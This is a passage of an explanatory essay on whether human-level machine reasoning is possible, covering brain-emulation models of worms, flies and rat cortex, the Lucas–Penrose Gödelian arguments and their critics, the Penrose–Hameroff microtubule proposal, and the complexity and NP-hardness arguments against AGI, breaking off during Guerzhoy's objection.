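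The cubic millimetre of mouse brain contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked only about 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's pulses. Checking the fruit fly map took 33 person-years.

### Which behaviour the models reproduce

Researchers published the first map of the nervous system of the worm C. elegans in 1986, after 15 years of work. According to an article on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, sceptics argue that since there is still no convincing digital worm, nobody can hope to simulate a bigger brain. OpenWorm, a project launched in 2011 to simulate the whole animal, can produce basic crawling. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it does not yet reproduce how the worm learns or how it navigates by chemicals and temperature.

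BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, gets closer by simulating 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and connecting them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The body's movements change what the simulated worm senses, and it zigzags through its environment much as a real worm does when following a chemical. Its forward motion gets worse if the modellers remove the connections between neurons, so the movement depends partly on the wiring. But the modellers had to set the properties of the synapses by searching for values that reproduced recorded brain activity.

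The fruit fly has given better results. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model with more than 127,000 leaking-bucket neurons, connected according to the wiring map. They adjusted only one number, which sets how strongly every synapse affects the next neuron. They chose its value so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would strongly activate a neuron that helps extend its feeding tube. The model's predictions then matched experiments in 91% of 164 cases, mostly about feeding and antenna grooming. It also correctly predicted that a little-known group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

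Shiu's team had only one number to adjust, which left little room to fit the model to the results they wanted. Its success therefore suggests that wiring and very simple neurons can explain a good deal about some behaviour. But the model has no body, and its neurons, unlike a living fly's, do not fire until someone stimulates them. Shiu also co-wrote the Zanichelli and colleagues report, whose online summary lists his shares in a company called Eon Systems as a competing interest.

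Another fly model, by Lappalainen and colleagues, covers about 45,000 neurons of the visual system. The researchers took its connections from the wiring map and trained the remaining settings on film clips until the model could detect motion. Its neurons then responded to movement much as the corresponding neurons in real flies do. With incorrect wiring, the model did much worse.

Vaxenburg and colleagues built the simulated fly that behaves most like a whole animal. It has a detailed body that walks, flies and makes sharp turns, controlled by an artificial neural network trained to follow the paths of real flies. Like the language model trained on the diary, it copies behavior without copying the brain that produces it, so it is not an emulation.

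No model of a mammal's brain reproduces the animal's behaviour in this way. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, built a detailed simulation of part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The project had no large wiring map, so its software connected neurons whose branches passed close together, then removed connections until their density was realistic. The simulation produced spontaneous activity like that of a living brain and responded realistically to simulated whisker movements. The European Union's Human Brain Project later pursued related goals with about €1 billion over ten years, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. Researchers have also run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, but only to test whether computers could handle them.

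### What a wiring map leaves out

A wiring map of a brain shows which neurons connect, but not everything about how those connections work. Electron microscope images contain little information about which chemicals a synapse uses or which receptors detect them, so Shiu's team had to rely on software predictions of whether each fly neuron excites or inhibits the others. The images also capture a dead brain at a single moment, so they don't show how its connections change as the animal learns.

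Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often flowed differently from what the wiring map would predict, because neurons also release molecules that affect cells without passing through a synapse. Some of these molecules are neuropeptides, which no existing simulation of the worm includes.

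As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet worms behave very much alike. An emulation may therefore not need to get every synapse right to behave like a worm, though it might need to if it is to behave like one particular worm.

Recordings from living brains could fill many of the gaps, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers can photograph a dead brain slowly, but a living mammal's brain is too deep and dense for current methods to record every cell. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose studying small animals to learn the rules by which a neuron's structure determines its activity, then using those rules to fill in the missing information for larger brains. This plan will not work if the rules differ between flies and people.

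### Possible, but with no date

If the brain works by processes that a computer can simulate closely enough, a computer that reasons as well as a person is possible. The worm and fly models make this a little more believable, since they reproduce some of the animals' behaviour using simplified copies of their wiring. But feeding and grooming are very different from proving theorems, and nobody has tested whether the same simplifications would preserve human reasoning.

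The words "before long" have much less support than the rest of the argument. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now expect human brain emulation to happen eventually, though probably not for a few decades. That forecast depends on prices as well as physics. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping one mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues say that newer software has made checking much cheaper, and that recent zebrafish maps cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping one human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion.

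By one estimate, fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so machines may well match human reasoning some other way first. Chalmers's argument is compatible with this. It also gives no reason to prefer one date for emulation over another, so someone could accept everything he says about physics and still think that emulating a human brain will take 50 years or 500, or will always cost more than anyone is willing to pay.

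## Whether human thought goes beyond computation

A computer can emulate a brain only if some program can reproduce what the brain does. Lucas and Penrose argue that no program can, because mathematicians can recognise truths that no machine following fixed rules can. Both start from a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Checking a proof in such a system is purely mechanical, so a computer can do it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the first incompleteness theorem is roughly that any consistent formal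 system capable of a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete.

Gödel gave every formula a number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He could then construct a formula that refers to itself. Suppose formula number 4,117 means "Formula number 4,117 has no proof in this system." Logicians call such a formula the system's Gödel sentence, or G.

If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, because checking proofs is mechanical. But G means that G has no proof in the system, so the system would have proved both G and its opposite. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G means, G is true.

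The theorem is only about what a particular system can prove. It does not show that some truths are impossible to prove in any system, though people often read it that way. Another system can easily prove G, for example by including it as an axiom, but the new system will then have its own Gödel sentence. The theorem does not apply to some simpler theories. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and so is a standard version of Euclid's geometry.

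The argument above shows only that G is true if the system is consistent. The system can prove that much itself, as Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. But it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So people who claim to know that G is true must have some way of knowing that the system is consistent.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

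1. A machine follows definite rules, so it corresponds to a formal system. The statements the machine can produce as true are the ones that system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
4. So no machine is an adequate model of the human mind.

Lucas describes the dispute as a game. His opponent proposes a machine, and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. The opponent may then build a better machine that includes this sentence, but that machine has a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a routine for adding Gödel sentences forever has one that the routine never adds. Lucas thinks random choices would not help either, because a machine that accepted statements at random would not look intelligent.

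Lucas's conclusion is narrower than it sounds. He accepts that machines may be much better than people in nearly every respect, and that engineers could simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, though not all of it at once. He calls the question the machine cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial". A machine could therefore diagnose diseases, plan a railway timetable and prove new theorems as well as any human specialist, and still fail Lucas's test because of one sentence about itself.

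Lucas even allows that people might build something complicated enough to answer the Gödel question correctly. He would then say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine. This concedes much to the view that an artificial system could reason as well as people.

### Turing's reply

Turing had already discussed this kind of argument in 1950, calling it the mathematical objection. He replied that every machine has limits of this kind, but people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has none. He also thought that humans give wrong answers too often to feel very superior when a machine gives one. He added that a person could outdo a particular machine in this way, but that there was "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines."

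Lucas answers that he is trying to show only that minds are different from machines, not that they are superior. For any machine his opponent chooses, he needs just one thing that a mind can do and that machine cannot. This deals with Turing's point about beating one machine at a time, but not with his point that nobody has proved that people are free of similar limits.

In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated how humans may also have limits with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that it is true, but if Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. So the fact that others can see the truth of a sentence that a machine cannot assert about itself does not by itself show that the machine lacks something all humans have.

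### Whether people know that they are consistent

Lucas's argument works only if the people who judge the Gödel sentence are consistent and know that they are. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to him in conversation that human beings might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove its own Gödel sentence.

Lucas replies that human inconsistencies are mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine. People who notice that they have contradicted themselves usually give up one of the claims, and they will not assert just anything. But this shows only that people do not act on every consequence of a contradiction. A contradiction that nobody had noticed could go a long time without doing much harm. Lucas himself mentions that the everyday idea of a set, which mathematicians had relied on, turned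 out to be inconsistent.

He also argues that we must assume we are consistent in order to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* objects that we could be inconsistent even if we have to assume otherwise.

Gödel's second theorem allows people to prove a system consistent from outside it. The mathematician Gerhard Gentzen did this for elementary arithmetic, using assumptions that go beyond it, but those assumptions must be consistent too. Mathematicians can always step outside a particular system in this way, but it is hard to see how anyone could step outside all of their own reasoning to check it.

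### Reasoners that make mistakes

A computer can follow its program perfectly and still print false statements, for example if the program is written to print "2 + 2 = 4" and then "2 + 2 = 5". Gödel's theorem applies to a machine's conclusions only if they are consistent, so it does not prevent a machine that sometimes makes mistakes from including its own Gödel sentence among its conclusions.

Turing thought that mistakes might help explain human ability. Rapaport quotes a 1951 paper in which Turing wrote that mathematicians sometimes find entirely new methods, and so unavoidably risk making mistakes. A machine could have the same freedom if we gave up the guarantee that it is always right.

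Lucas considers a machine that, when it finds two statements that contradict each other, rejects the one with the longer proof. He objects that such a machine would be arbitrary and irrational, since it would accept a form of argument on one occasion and refuse it on another. He also thinks a machine that corrected its errors properly would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. That would be true if it eventually removed every error, but a machine could correct errors whenever it found them, as mathematicians do, and never remove them all. For example, mathematicians took 11 years to find the flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map.

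Penrose (1996), replying to critics of his book *Shadows of the Mind*, says that such errors are irrelevant because he is interested in what human mathematicians could establish in principle. Mathematicians can correct their mistakes, which they judge against an ideal standard of proof. Penrose argues that this ideal lies beyond computation.

Penrose grants that it might seem reasonable to suppose that mathematicians are entirely computational even though the ideal they strive for is not. He then asks how they could come close to an ideal that no computation can reach.

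Ordinary programs do something similar, however. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. Yet a program can run others for a million steps, report which ones stopped, and recognise many simple endless loops, so it will give the right answer for a great many programs. Mathematicians could also approximate a non-computable ideal by computing.

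### Whether people could recognise their own system

To find a machine's Gödel sentence, Lucas needs to know which formal system the machine corresponds to. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that the system behind human mathematics might be too complex for any human to understand. If so, Lucas could have a complete description of his own mind and still be unable to work out its Gödel sentence. Lucas answers that other mathematicians and computers could help him.

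But besides working out the sentence, he has to know that it is true. Chalmers accepts for the sake of argument that human mathematical ability is sound, meaning that it leads only to true conclusions, and supposes that some formal system F captures it. By Gödel's theorem, people could not then prove that F is consistent by mathematical reasoning alone. Chalmers finds this unsurprising, since F might be as complicated as the brain.

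If brain scans showed that the formal system F describes human mathematical reasoning, people who trusted their own reasoning could infer that F is consistent. Chalmers replies that they would be relying on their eyes and instruments as well as on F. Gödel's theorem limits what F can prove by itself, so they could learn more from outside evidence without contradicting the theorem. A computer that received the same scans could learn the same thing.

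Penrose argued in his book that people could see that F is sound, because mathematicians do not rely on rules they find dubious, so each of F's axioms and rules would be obviously acceptable to us. Chalmers objects that a simulation of a brain would not be written as axioms and rules. It would take a mathematical statement as input, compute for a long time, and output "yes" or "no". Logicians can translate any such program into axioms and rules, but a single rule might then be as complicated as the whole brain, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it ever leads to a false conclusion.

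In his 1996 reply, Penrose agrees that an algorithm like this is logically possible but calls it very far-fetched. It would have to handle mathematical questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions played no role in the lives of our remote ancestors. He thinks it more likely that natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability is not computational.

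This is a reasonable question about biology, but it is no longer a proof from Gödel's theorem. Natural selection did not prepare our ancestors for chess or contract law either, and people learned both with more general abilities. Penrose needs a separate reason to believe that a general ability to understand cannot be a computation.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not establish truths by using an algorithm they can know to be sound, and Chalmers accepts this. They disagree about whether mathematicians might be using an algorithm whose soundness they cannot know. Gödel left both possibilities open in a 1951 lecture, saying that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believes that Gödel thought there were no such problems, but Gödel's theorem does not settle whether any exist.

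### Penrose's newer argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to look at F and see that it is sound. Penrose considers it the central one, and complained that almost all his critics had missed it. In outline, it runs:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures every method of mathematical proof available to me.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
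3. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". If I am F, this assumption is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just worked this out from the assumption that I am F, and F′ should be able to do whatever I can do with that assumption.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

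Chalmers found no quick refutation of this argument and considered it much better than Lucas's. He eventually decided that its weak point is the premise that a reasoner knows its own reasoning is sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's critics, he argued that this premise leads to a contradiction even if the reasoner is not a computer.

Suppose that a mathematician is certain that her beliefs are consistent. She can do basic arithmetic and draw simple logical conclusions, and she knows what she believes. She can use Gödel's method to construct a sentence S equivalent to "I do not believe S." If she believed S, she would also believe that she believed it. But S means that she does not believe it, so her beliefs would contradict each other. She can follow this reasoning, so she concludes that if she is consistent, she does not believe S. Since she is certain that she is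 consistent, she concludes that she does not believe S. But this is what S means, so she now believes S, and her beliefs contradict each other.

This argument doesn't depend on how her brain works. Penrose blames the contradiction in his argument on the assumption that the reasoner is a formal system, but Chalmers derives a very similar contradiction without that assumption. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly says the Gödelian argument relies on essentially the same assumption as a known paradox about knowledge, so we should be wary of it.

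Penrose answers that the contradiction arises only because Chalmers lets the mathematician have certain beliefs about any sentence. He restricts his own argument to claims that a particular computation will never stop, such as the claim that a search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will never end. Chalmers's sentence S is not a claim of this type. Penrose then imagines a reasoner that correctly judges every claim of this type and trusts its own judgments, and he finds no contradiction in it.

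The imaginary reasoner shows that self-trust can be harmless. But it is not a computer, because no program could answer all those questions, and Penrose has not shown that people resemble it. If a computer is consistent, a search through its proofs for a contradiction will never stop. That is a claim of the restricted type, and by Gödel's second theorem the computer cannot prove it. Penrose therefore still needs the premise that people are certain, with no possibility of error, that their own methods are sound. Someone who thinks we merely have very good reasons to trust mathematics can reject this premise without giving up any theorem.

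### The quantum proposal

If human thought is not computational, some physical process in the brain must be responsible. Computers can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, so Penrose relies on the new theory he expects physicists to find. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that the process occurs in microtubules, thin protein tubes that help give cells their shape and serve as tracks for moving materials.

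In quantum mechanics, a molecule can be in a superposition, which is a combination of several states, such as two different shapes. Normally, when someone measures the molecule, only one of these states appears, seemingly at random. Penrose and Hameroff suggest that the proteins in many microtubules enter a shared superposition, which ends without a measurement because of an effect of gravity. They think the outcome is not random, that no program could calculate it, and that it influences how neurons signal to one another.

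For Penrose's proposal to explain mathematical insight, quantum superpositions in the brain must last long enough, gravity must end them, the outcome must be non-computable, and it must affect what people conclude. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The philosopher Tim Maudlin doubts that Gödel's theorem has any connection with the physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several physical objections that the vision scientist Stanley Klein raised in 1995. The brain is warm, and its proteins can vibrate in an enormous number of ways. Penrose accepts that neurons fire by ordinary non-quantum processes, but he did not explain which changes to synapses a quantum process could make that an ordinary one could not.

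In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long a quantum superposition could last in the warm brain. Surrounding molecules interact with a superposition and quickly destroy its quantum behaviour, a process called decoherence. By his estimate, this would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules and as little as 10⁻²⁰ seconds for firing neurons. The brain processes that matter for thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so by his figures decoherence in a microtubule would be at least ten billion times faster.

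Hameroff and two colleagues, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski, replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. He had assumed that the states in the superposition were much further apart than they had proposed. With their assumptions, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still 10 to 100 times shorter than a thousandth of a second. They argued that ordered water and a gel of protein around the microtubules might protect the superpositions for longer. Their case depends on this protection, so it needs to be measured directly in living neurons.

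### What the experiments measured

Researchers have since found some unexpected behaviour in microtubules, though mostly in response to ultraviolet light. In 2023, Aarat Kalra, Gregory Scholes and colleagues reported that energy from light could travel about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule, further than the standard theory explained. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shortened this distance. But 6.6 nanometres is shorter than one of the tube's protein units, and the researchers did not measure signals between neurons.

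In 2024, Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues found that tubulin proteins gave off light more efficiently when they formed microtubules than when they were separate. They used calculations to explain this as a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together. If they are right, some quantum effects can survive in warm, disordered protein structures, which weakens the general objection that biology is too messy for them. But the experiment did not show a superposition that lasted long enough to influence a thought.

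An experiment on rats, also from 2024, is closer to what Hameroff proposes. Michael Wiest and colleagues gave some rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then exposed them to isoflurane. The treated rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex that turns them upright. This suggests that microtubules are involved in how the anaesthetic works. It does not show that the connection is quantum, since the drug could change how cells transport materials or affect them in other ways. The experiment also measured how quickly rats became unconscious, not how well they solved problems.

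Physicists have tested the gravitational part of the proposal separately. In a laboratory beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, they looked for the faint radiation that a simple theory of gravity-induced collapse predicts. They did not find it, and in 2021 they ruled out the simplest version of that theory. Penrose's version does not predict this radiation, so the experiment did not rule it out.

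None of these experiments tested whether a process in the brain is non-computable. Even a long-lasting superposition in a human neuron would not show that the brain does something non-computable, because a program could in principle simulate the superposition if it obeyed the present laws of quantum mechanics. If Penrose's new physics turned out to be real, engineers might build a machine that uses it.

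### The demand for a proof

Rapaport argues that only a mathematical or logical proof could fully establish that thinking is not computable, because computability is a mathematical idea. Failing to write a program is not enough, since someone else might succeed later.

Turing's result about programs that stop is the standard example of such a proof. Suppose that a program H could correctly predict whether any given program stops. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such program H can exist.

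Mathematicians do not dispute this proof. Rapaport points out that no argument that human thought is non-computable has won similar acceptance, and that most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong. He concludes from this that there is no known logical reason to think AI will fail.

This conclusion is fair, but it is weaker than the claim that thought is computable. Rapaport says that "cognition" may be too vague for anyone to prove things about it. If that vagueness makes a proof of non-computability impossible, we cannot learn much from the lack of one. It also rules out a proof that all thought is computable. AI researchers can only support that claim bit by bit, by writing programs that do what people do.

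Rapaport also separates the results of thinking from the methods people use. The philosopher Aaron Sloman asks how slicing one corner off a flat-sided solid changes its numbers of corners, edges and faces. Many people can picture the answer for a cube, which gains two corners, three edges and one face. Sloman argues that digital computers cannot reproduce the ancient forms of spatial reasoning behind such discoveries. Rapaport replies that AI only has to find some computation that reaches the same results.

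### What would count as evidence

No list of correct answers could prove that a human ability is non-computable. The philosopher David Boyer pointed out in 1983 that everything a person says in a lifetime is finite, so a program could store it all and repeat it. Lucas objects that he is interested in what a living person could still go on to do. That is a reasonable definition of an ability, but observers then have to infer the ability from a limited sample.

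Some samples of human reasoning would be very persuasive evidence that thought goes beyond computation. Suppose a woman could look at any computer program and correctly say whether it would ever stop. She would have to be right about programs of every length, including ones that correspond to famous unsolved problems, and mathematicians would have to confirm many of her answers later by proof. Some unknown program could still give the same answers, but this explanation would become less believable as she kept solving harder problems.

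Real mathematicians are nothing like her. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes takes only a few lines to write, but people have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists, and nobody has proved the answer. Mathematicians solve some problems brilliantly and get stuck on others, which is what we would expect if they were using very good but imperfect programs.

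Evidence could also come from physics. Physicists would need a well-tested theory that describes a process no program can simulate. Neuroscientists would then need to find this process in neurons and show that people reason worse when it is blocked, and that the loss is not just a side effect of damaging or sedating the neurons. Penrose and Hameroff have suggested looking in microtubules, but without such a theory, experimenters do not know what a non-computable process there would look like.

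## Whether a human-like mind is too complex to model or learn

Someone who rejects the arguments of Lucas and Penrose can still think that human-level machine reasoning is out of reach, because even if some program could reproduce human thought, people might never find it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people can't find such a program because the brain is too complex to model mathematically. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that learning one from examples of human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time. Both groups are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that can handle the whole range of problems that people can.

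### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A payroll program with a million lines is complicated, but it follows strict rules, so it is a logic system. A complex system has these properties:

- It evolves, so its parts and behaviour change over time.
- Its parts depend on one another.
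- Several forces act in it at once.
- It is not in equilibrium, for example because energy keeps flowing through it.
- What it does depends on its context.
- The range of states it can be in does not stay fixed.

Conversations have several of these properties. The word "fine" can start or end a quarrel, depending on what the speakers said before, and each reply changes what the next one will mean. But Landgrebe and Smith's category extends well beyond human affairs, to all organisms and all of inanimate nature.

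Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, notes that Landgrebe and Smith's book almost defines complex systems as systems that nobody can model well enough to build reliable technology. On that definition, it is trivially true that complex systems resist modelling, and the question is whether human thinking is complex in this sense. He also notes that the textbook they cite on complex systems contradicts them, since it describes such systems as algorithmic and denies that they are incomprehensible.

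### From complexity to impossibility

Rapaport lists the steps of their book's argument, which in shortened form are:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

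Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist, such as large language models, which produce mostly correct syntax. But they think intelligent behaviour needs all the brain's processes working together, and they point out that a drug that disturbs only some of them impairs thinking. Such drug effects are good evidence that human thinking depends on these processes, but weak evidence that every intelligent system needs the same ones.

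### Why they think learning from data fails

One possible objection is that a neural network avoids step 4, because it learns from examples and nobody has to write the equations. Landgrebe and Smith reply that human behaviour is non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. For example, one die rolled 6,000 times and 6,000 dice rolled once each both average about 3.5.

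They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters's work on economics. A gambler starts with £100, and each round multiplies her money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of these gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who wins once and loses once ends up with £100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = £90. Over many rounds, wins and losses roughly balance, so almost every gambler loses about 5% a round, while a few lucky ones keep the average growing.

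Training a network reduces its average error on past examples. Statistical theory guarantees a similar error on new cases only if they come from the same probability distribution. For example, a network that had perfectly learned commuters' habits from 2019 records would have made very poor predictions for April 2020. Landgrebe and Smith think that people and their surroundings always change in this way, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate.

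They use the same point against a theorem that supporters of neural networks often cite, which shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. They correctly reply that the theorem does not show that training will find the right weights, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate.

But a model can succeed without a guarantee that it will. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet anyone can calculate the chances of every outcome. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that their example is unusually simple, and say that real complex systems lack its regular patterns. So the argument depends on how regular human behaviour is, and on how much of that regularity remains when circumstances change. Commuters in April 2020, for example, still spoke the same language and did arithmetic in the same way.

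People, like machines, can learn only from the past. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. If they are right, at least one physical system has this ability, so they need a further reason to think that no artificial system could have it.

### A limit of current mathematics

Rapaport separates the claim that nobody knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems from the claim that no such method is possible. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but Rapaport thinks they support only the first. They write, for example, that complex systems do not fit any "known type of mathematical model".

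They say they mean impossible for mathematical reasons, and they compare their claim to Turing's result that no program can always determine whether another will stop. Turing proved his result, but Rapaport finds no such proof in their book. They argue instead that a solution would take a discovery even more far-reaching than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

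In their 2026 article, Landgrebe and Smith still call AGI mathematically impossible, but they grant that their view is compatible with simulating a brain in principle. They say the necessary models are unobtainable in practice. Rapaport thought they had shown something close to this, but he added the qualifier "currently" to the claim.

### Whether the model has to be perfect

Rapaport also denies that AGI needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which no human driver has. They also complain that programs miss puns and give routine answers to urgent cries for help, but people sometimes do both. Human abilities vary, so a machine only has to perform within the human range.

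Leaving out detail can even help. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that all thinking has to leave things out, because anyone who tried to take in everything could not act.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the errors of an approximate model grow exponentially. Such errors would make it useless for forecasting what a particular judge will say on a given day, but a machine can reason as well as the judge without predicting what she will say.

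Their objection to a perfect simulation is weak for the same reason. They say that an exact simulation of one person's brain would only reproduce one course of events and would not forecast an open environment. But that person could not forecast the environment either, and the machine only has to match her.

Rapaport compares their argument to the claim that nobody can reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough. He did not claim to know how to achieve AGI. In 2023 he thought that language models lacked a real ability to reason and plan, and he expected AGI to need other methods as well, such as programs that handle explicit symbols.

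### What they say about recent results

In a 2026 article, Landgrebe and Smith attribute much of the recent rise in AI test scores to flawed tests and to answers that leaked into the training data. They add that bad tests do not prove that AGI is impossible, and that models still show measurable, though more modest, ability on tests designed to prevent leaks.

They also predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests, because machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes. Taken literally, the prediction is already false, since most long messages that people type into chatbots are new, and chatbots answer many of them sensibly. A more plausible version is that machines will fail when a problem is unlike anything in their training. To test this, someone would first have to specify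 how different a problem must be.

### Easy to check, hard to solve

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is computation, so they accept that a program for it exists. But they claim that finding one by learning from data is NP-hard.

Suppose you have parcels weighing 3, 8, 14, 21, 27 and 35 kilograms and want to know whether some of them add up to exactly 49 kilograms. If someone suggests 8, 14 and 27, you can check the answer in seconds. To find it yourself, you might have to try all 64 combinations. Each extra parcel doubles that number. With 100 parcels, a computer that tried a billion combinations a second could take about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods are faster, but in the hardest cases the time needed still grows exponentially with every known method.

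Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, and NP is the class for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. Sudoku, for example, is easy to check but seems hard to solve (Quanta Magazine, 2023). The parcel problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP.

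Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. The question was still open in June 2026, according to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity. Any result that an NP-hard problem is intractable therefore assumes that no fast method exists, as most experts believe.

Even an NP-hard problem can have many easy cases. For example, if every parcel weighs an even number of kilograms and the target weight is odd, no selection of parcels can add up to the target, however many parcels there are.

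### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. They make her job easier than it would be in real life. She has perfect records of what people do in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Each situation s is a string of n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia can take as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with behaviours. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies:

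Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must exceed that probability. The margin can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia's probability of finding such a program, δ(n), can be just as small.

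For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them suit each situation. A random choice is right 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the program needs to be right only 1.01% of the time.

### The proof in outline

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of binary digits and labels each string 0 or 1. You know in advance that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to find out which. This is hard because a short program can produce labels that look random to anyone who doesn't know the program. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable in general.

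Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method M solves Dr. Ingenia's problem fast.
2. Give M the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on new strings. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, conclude that a perfect short program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.
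5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance fast. Since nothing can, M does not exist.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that nobody will build a human-like mind through machine learning in the next few decades, except by an astronomically unlikely accident. It also applies this result to substantial parts of the mind, such as language and reasoning, and calls existing AI systems "decoys".

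### What the theorem proves

The theorem shows only that, if NP-hard problems cannot be solved quickly, as is usually assumed, no single fast method can learn from every source whose samples a computer can generate quickly. It does not show that human behaviour is a source from which no fast method can learn.

Guerzhoy's main objection, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), is that the data source changes between van Rooij and colleagues' statement of the problem and their proof. They introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 2 of the proof the learning method M receives data from an arbitrary source. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on that source, in which case the proof would not reach its contradiction.

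Guerzhoy shows the gap in the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would still work, and would seem to show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, but neural networks have done this since 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no computer can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

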